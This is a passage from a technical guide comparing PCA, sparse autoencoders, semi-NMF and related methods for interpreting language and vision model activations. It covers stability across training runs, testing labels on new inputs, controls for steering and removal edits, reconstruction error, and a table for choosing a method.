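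Stability varies just as much among SAEs, so a single figure for SAEs in general would be misleading. Delisle and Tan report that Paulo and Belrose found only 30% of SAE directions in both of two runs on Llama 3 8B. In Delisle and Tan's own experiments on eight models, 46% to 66% of directions recurred for TopK SAEs, and 69% to 85% for SAEs with a penalty on the size of the coefficients.

Such a penalty also shows that stability is not accuracy. Delisle and Tan added one to a TopK SAE for Pythia-1.4B and increased its strength:

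| Penalty strength | Directions shared by two runs | Active directions per token | Variance unexplained outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 64 | 23% |
| 0.3 | 72% | 63 | 23% |
| 3 | 88% | about 50 | 27% |
| 10 | 93% | 8 | 54% |

Up to a point, the penalty improved stability with almost no loss of accuracy in describing the activations. Beyond that, the results of the two runs became more similar but described the activations less well. Stability alone therefore doesn't show that a component is a unit of the network, although an unstable component is a poor candidate for one.

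### Labels on new inputs

An analyst can't test a label on the samples used to write it. The analyst should use the label to predict which new samples contain the component before looking at their coefficients.

Delisle and Tan automated this with two language models. One read passages that activated an SAE direction and wrote a description, and the other used the description to predict which new passages would activate the direction. The score is the probability that the second model ranks an activating passage above an inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5. For the most important directions in Pythia-1.4B, the average score was 0.55 when Qwen wrote the descriptions and Mistral judged them, but 0.67 when they swapped roles. When Delisle and Tan removed PC1 before training, the scores were 0.73 and 0.74. A difference of 0.12 between two methods could therefore come from using different judges.

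A test with equal numbers of active and inactive samples also makes labels look more precise than they are. Suppose a label fits 90% of the tokens that activate a component and 5% of those that don't. On a balanced test, it is right 92.5% of the time. But if the component is active on one token in 1,000, fewer than 2% of the tokens that fit the label will activate it. The test should include a large random sample of ordinary text.

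Testing also requires a rule for when a component counts as active. This is easy for an SAE, whose coefficients are mostly zero, but PCA coefficients are almost never exactly zero. The same difficulty arose when Bağcı and colleagues applied DUNE to Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, because DUNE's subunits respond weakly to many inputs. When any activation above 1% of a unit's maximum counted as active, the descriptions of some SAEs' units scored higher than those of DUNE's. With a threshold of 25%, DUNE scored higher than every other method.

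A label can be tested without a threshold by using it to predict how strongly a component responds. Bağcı and colleagues used one set of images to choose a concept for each image component. They then had a separate vision-language model estimate how strongly that concept was present in new images, and correlated the estimates with the component's activations. This is a much harder test than recognising what the top nine images have in common, because the label also has to predict weak and absent responses. Each end of a PCA component needs its own label and test.

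### Removing and steering

Testing whether the network uses a component requires changing the activations and running the rest of the model. The analyst should first write down what ought to change and what ought to stay the same. If a component represents French text, adding it should make French words more likely without making the text incoherent.

Let x be a centred activation and v a component of length 1. Steering replaces x with x + αv, and removal replaces it with

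x − (x·v)v

For steering, the control is simple. Choose a random direction u of length 1 and add αu. For removal, the obvious control is unfair, because a random direction usually contains much less of the activation than a principal component does. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction holds on average 1/4,096 of the variance, while PC1 may hold 90%. To change each activation by the same distance, use

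x − (x·v)u

and repeat this with many random directions. Real activations rarely vary along most random directions, so the network may respond to them less. A stricter control takes u from the difference between two randomly chosen activations. If v changes the predicted output more than 99 such directions do, the size of the edit is an unlikely explanation.

Removing components one at a time can be misleading when they overlap. Semi-NMF could represent the sample (2,1) as 5(1,−1) + 3(−1,2). Removing the first component leaves (−3,6), with a squared error of 50. Removing both leaves (0,0), with a squared error of 5. Each component therefore looks very important when removed alone, mainly because it cancels part of the other.

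Delisle and Tan found signs that SAE directions can cancel each other. They removed each of the 50 most important directions in GPT-2 separately, then removed only the part of each that lies outside PC1. The second edit left the reconstruction of PC1 intact but caused 97.5% as much total damage as the first. The directions probably normally cancel outside PC1, so removing one leaves the others unbalanced. Removing overlapping components both separately and together exposes this problem. PCA avoids it because orthogonal components can't cancel.

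The replacement value also matters. The earlier finding that few of GPT-2's top 50 SAE directions recurred in another run came from setting each direction to zero. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each active value with another active value of the same direction, 83% of the top 50 recurred. Setting a direction to zero tests whether the model depends on it at all, while swapping active values tests whether the model depends on the exact amount.

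A good test also includes an edit that should have no effect. In another experiment, Delisle and Tan gave models sentences whose subject determines whether the next word is "is" or "are". They changed the subject from singular to plural or the reverse, and copied the coefficients of five SAE directions from the changed sentence into the original. As a control, they copied the coefficients of the same five directions from a sentence in which only an irrelevant noun had changed. An edit succeeded if the first copy switched the verb and the second did not.

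In Gemma-2-2B, the edits succeeded about 65% of the time, while edits using five directions chosen from random sets of other active SAE directions never succeeded. In GPT-2, edits using the original importance ranking also had a 0% success rate, but excluding directions aligned with PC1 raised it to 9%, and doubling the size of the edit raised it to 49%. These results support the selected directions, although the random ones may have changed the activations less. Testing random edits of equal size would settle this.

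Bağcı and colleagues show why an analyst has to measure unwanted effects too. They had a vision-language model describe photographs and tried to remove one object, such as a cake, from the description. To choose what to edit, they measured which units supported a "yes" answer when the model was asked whether the object was present. The table covers 2,955 pairs of images and objects.

| Edit | Target object removed | Other objects kept |
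|---|---|---|
| Archetypal SAE, reconstruction without an edit | 9% | 80% |
| BatchTopK SAE, reconstruction without an edit | 3% | 93% |
| BatchTopK SAE, all supporting directions set to zero | 11% | 79% |
| BatchTopK SAE, strong edit of the same directions | 98% | 3% |
| DUNE, all supporting subunits set to zero | 69% | 56% |

The strong edit removed nearly every target, but only by ruining the description. The first row shows that replacing the activations with the archetypal SAE's reconstruction removed 9% of the targets even without an edit. Analysts should therefore measure an edit's effect against the unedited reconstruction or, as Delisle and Tan did, add only the intended change to the original activation. Bağcı and colleagues did not include PCA, semi-NMF or random directions in this experiment.

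### Error with the same number of coefficients

Which method does best depends heavily on the test. Reconstruction gives the clearest result. Delisle and Tan compared PCA with TopK SAEs, allowing each 64 coefficients per token. Fixed PCA used the same 64 components for every token, starting after PC1. Adaptive PCA chose the 64 with the largest coefficients for each token separately. The table gives the variance unexplained outside PC1:

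| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 34% | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-2 | 54% | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 59% | 47% | 32% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52% | 44% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 59% | 25% |

The SAE had the lowest error in all nine models tested. These errors are for activations from the training set, but the SAEs' errors on new text, given earlier, were almost the same.

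The Eckart–Young theorem still holds, because it covers only methods that use the same 64 directions for every token. Adaptive PCA, like an SAE, can use different directions for different tokens, and this alone accounts for 23% to 57% of the SAE's advantage over fixed PCA, depending on the model. The rest arises because the SAE has more directions and they need not be orthogonal. The GPT-2 SAE chooses from 3,072 directions and adaptive PCA from 767.

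64 coefficients do not carry the same amount of information in each method. Recording which 64 directions a token uses takes up to about 444 bits for the SAE, about 313 for adaptive PCA and none for fixed PCA. An SAE also has many more directions to store. PCA may still be the better choice for a compact summary of a small dataset.

### Ratings of components in vision models

Bağcı and colleagues compared methods, including semi-NMF, on a DINOv2 layer with 768 neurons and measured interpretability in several ways. They used 192 components for PCA, because this number gave it the best results, and about 6,144 units for each of the other methods.

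Three vision-language models compared the nine images that most strongly activated each of two units, and voted on which set was more coherent. The first column of the table shows how often each method won. The second shows the correlation, on new images, between a unit's activation and the concept chosen to explain it. The third shows the average CLIP similarity of a unit's top 30 images. The last two columns show how well each method preserved the activations and the model's ability to classify images.

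| Method | Judges' win rate | Correlation with label | Image similarity | Variance explained | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original neurons | 43% | 0.10 | 0.60 | 100% | 84.3% |
| PCA | 54% | 0.14 | 0.63 | 84% | 81.8% |
| Semi-NMF | 78% | 0.26 | 0.56 | 57% | 78.3% |
| TopK SAE | 47% | 0.27 | 0.61 | 89% | 82.2% |
| Archetypal SAE | 56% | 0.33 | 0.65 | 85% | 81.3% |
| DUNE | 67% | 0.34 | 0.68 | 100% | 84.3% |

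Semi-NMF came first with the judges but last on image similarity, below even the original neurons. The judges were told to count a shared colour or texture as coherent, while CLIP may respond more to the objects in an image. The judges also saw only nine images, and a component's lower-ranked images may be less coherent. Semi-NMF did not lead with the judges on a second vision transformer, where it won 47% of its comparisons, compared with 55% for the TopK SAE and 63% for the archetypal SAE.

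The likely causes of Semi-NMF's poor reconstruction are the sparsity penalty, the optimisation and the smaller sample of 400,000 image tokens that Bağcı and colleagues used to fit it. The sign constraint can't be the cause because, by Gillis and Kumar's argument, 769 components with non-negative coefficients are enough to reconstruct any activation in 768 dimensions exactly, and this version had 6,144.

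The comparison put PCA at a disadvantage by giving it far fewer components and showing the judges only the images at the positive end of each one. But adding more components lowered PCA's interpretability scores, even though it improved the reconstruction.

The comparison also favours DUNE because Bağcı and colleagues chose the settings for the SAEs and semi-NMF by balancing reconstruction against sparsity, rather than by interpretability. The original SAE design explained only 48% of the variance, which suggests it did not work well at those settings.

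### Steering benchmarks

Steering results conflict more openly. *AxBench* (2025) concludes that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, using AxBench's ratings on two layers of Gemma 2 9B and labels from Stack Exchange forums. Both results can be true if the outcome depends on the layer, the concepts and the method for picking an SAE direction for each concept.

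*AxBench* uses a language model to score from 0 to 2 how clearly a concept appears in a piece of text, with instructions to ignore grammar and logic. A method that repeats the concept's name until the text makes no sense would score well on this alone. The score therefore has to be combined with a measure of fluency, as Shafran and colleagues did when they found that semi-NMF steered better than SAEs.

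### Why the rankings differ

These benchmarks measure different things, and improving one score may not improve another. Delisle and Tan found that removing PC1 before training an SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B reduced the error outside PC1 by a third and raised the share of the SAE's top 50 directions that recurred across runs from 6% to 99.5%. But when they used the SAE's directions to classify texts by topic, sentiment and emotion, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. They also cite SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, which found that a better balance between sparsity and reconstruction does not reliably make concepts easier to detect or separate.

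The methods also differ in how many directions they use, how much data they need and whether they use labels. An SAE with thousands of directions can give a rare topic its own direction, while PCA with 64 components has to combine it with others. This helps the SAE on large datasets that cover many topics, but a few hundred sentences may not be enough for it to learn those directions. Steering with a difference of means uses labels, which gives it an advantage in tests of concepts that someone has already named, but it can't find concepts that nobody has labeled.

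A fair comparison would use the same number of components, number active per sample, data and labels for every method, and include random directions as a baseline. Few published comparisons do all of this, so an analyst should give more weight to tests on their own data than to a general ranking.

### Choosing a method

| Purpose and data | Method to try first | Main risk | Test that exposes it |
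|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing activations or checking them for outliers | PCA | A few extreme tokens determine PC1 and hide the remaining error | Report the error outside PC1 and refit without the extreme tokens |
| Summarising the main differences among a few hundred averaged activations | PCA | Components with similar variances mix | Compare components and principal angles across halves of the data |
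| Finding a direction for a contrast with labelled examples | Difference of means | The direction captures topic or format | Test on new topics and include an edit that should have no effect |
| Finding parts in non-negative activations, such as those of a ReLU image network | NMF | Several different factorisations fit equally well | Restart from random values and compare matches with a non-negative baseline |
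| Studying a narrow topic in activations of mixed sign, with little data | Semi-NMF with sparse components | Components cancel, or their labels describe the opposite of their effect | Remove components separately and together, and fix the sign before steering |
| Studying a layer's weights without collecting inputs | SVD | Singular directions mix separate mechanisms, or the model rarely uses them | Measure their effect on real inputs and compare with rotated directions |
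| Finding many rare features in a large, varied dataset | SAE | Directions change between runs, and the reconstruction alters the model's output | Retrain from another start and run the model on the unedited reconstruction |
| Studying an ordered or cyclic concept, such as months | PCA, interpreting the whole plane | Smooth or correlated data produce a curve that the model does not use | Compare with random data of equal smoothness and move activations along the curve |
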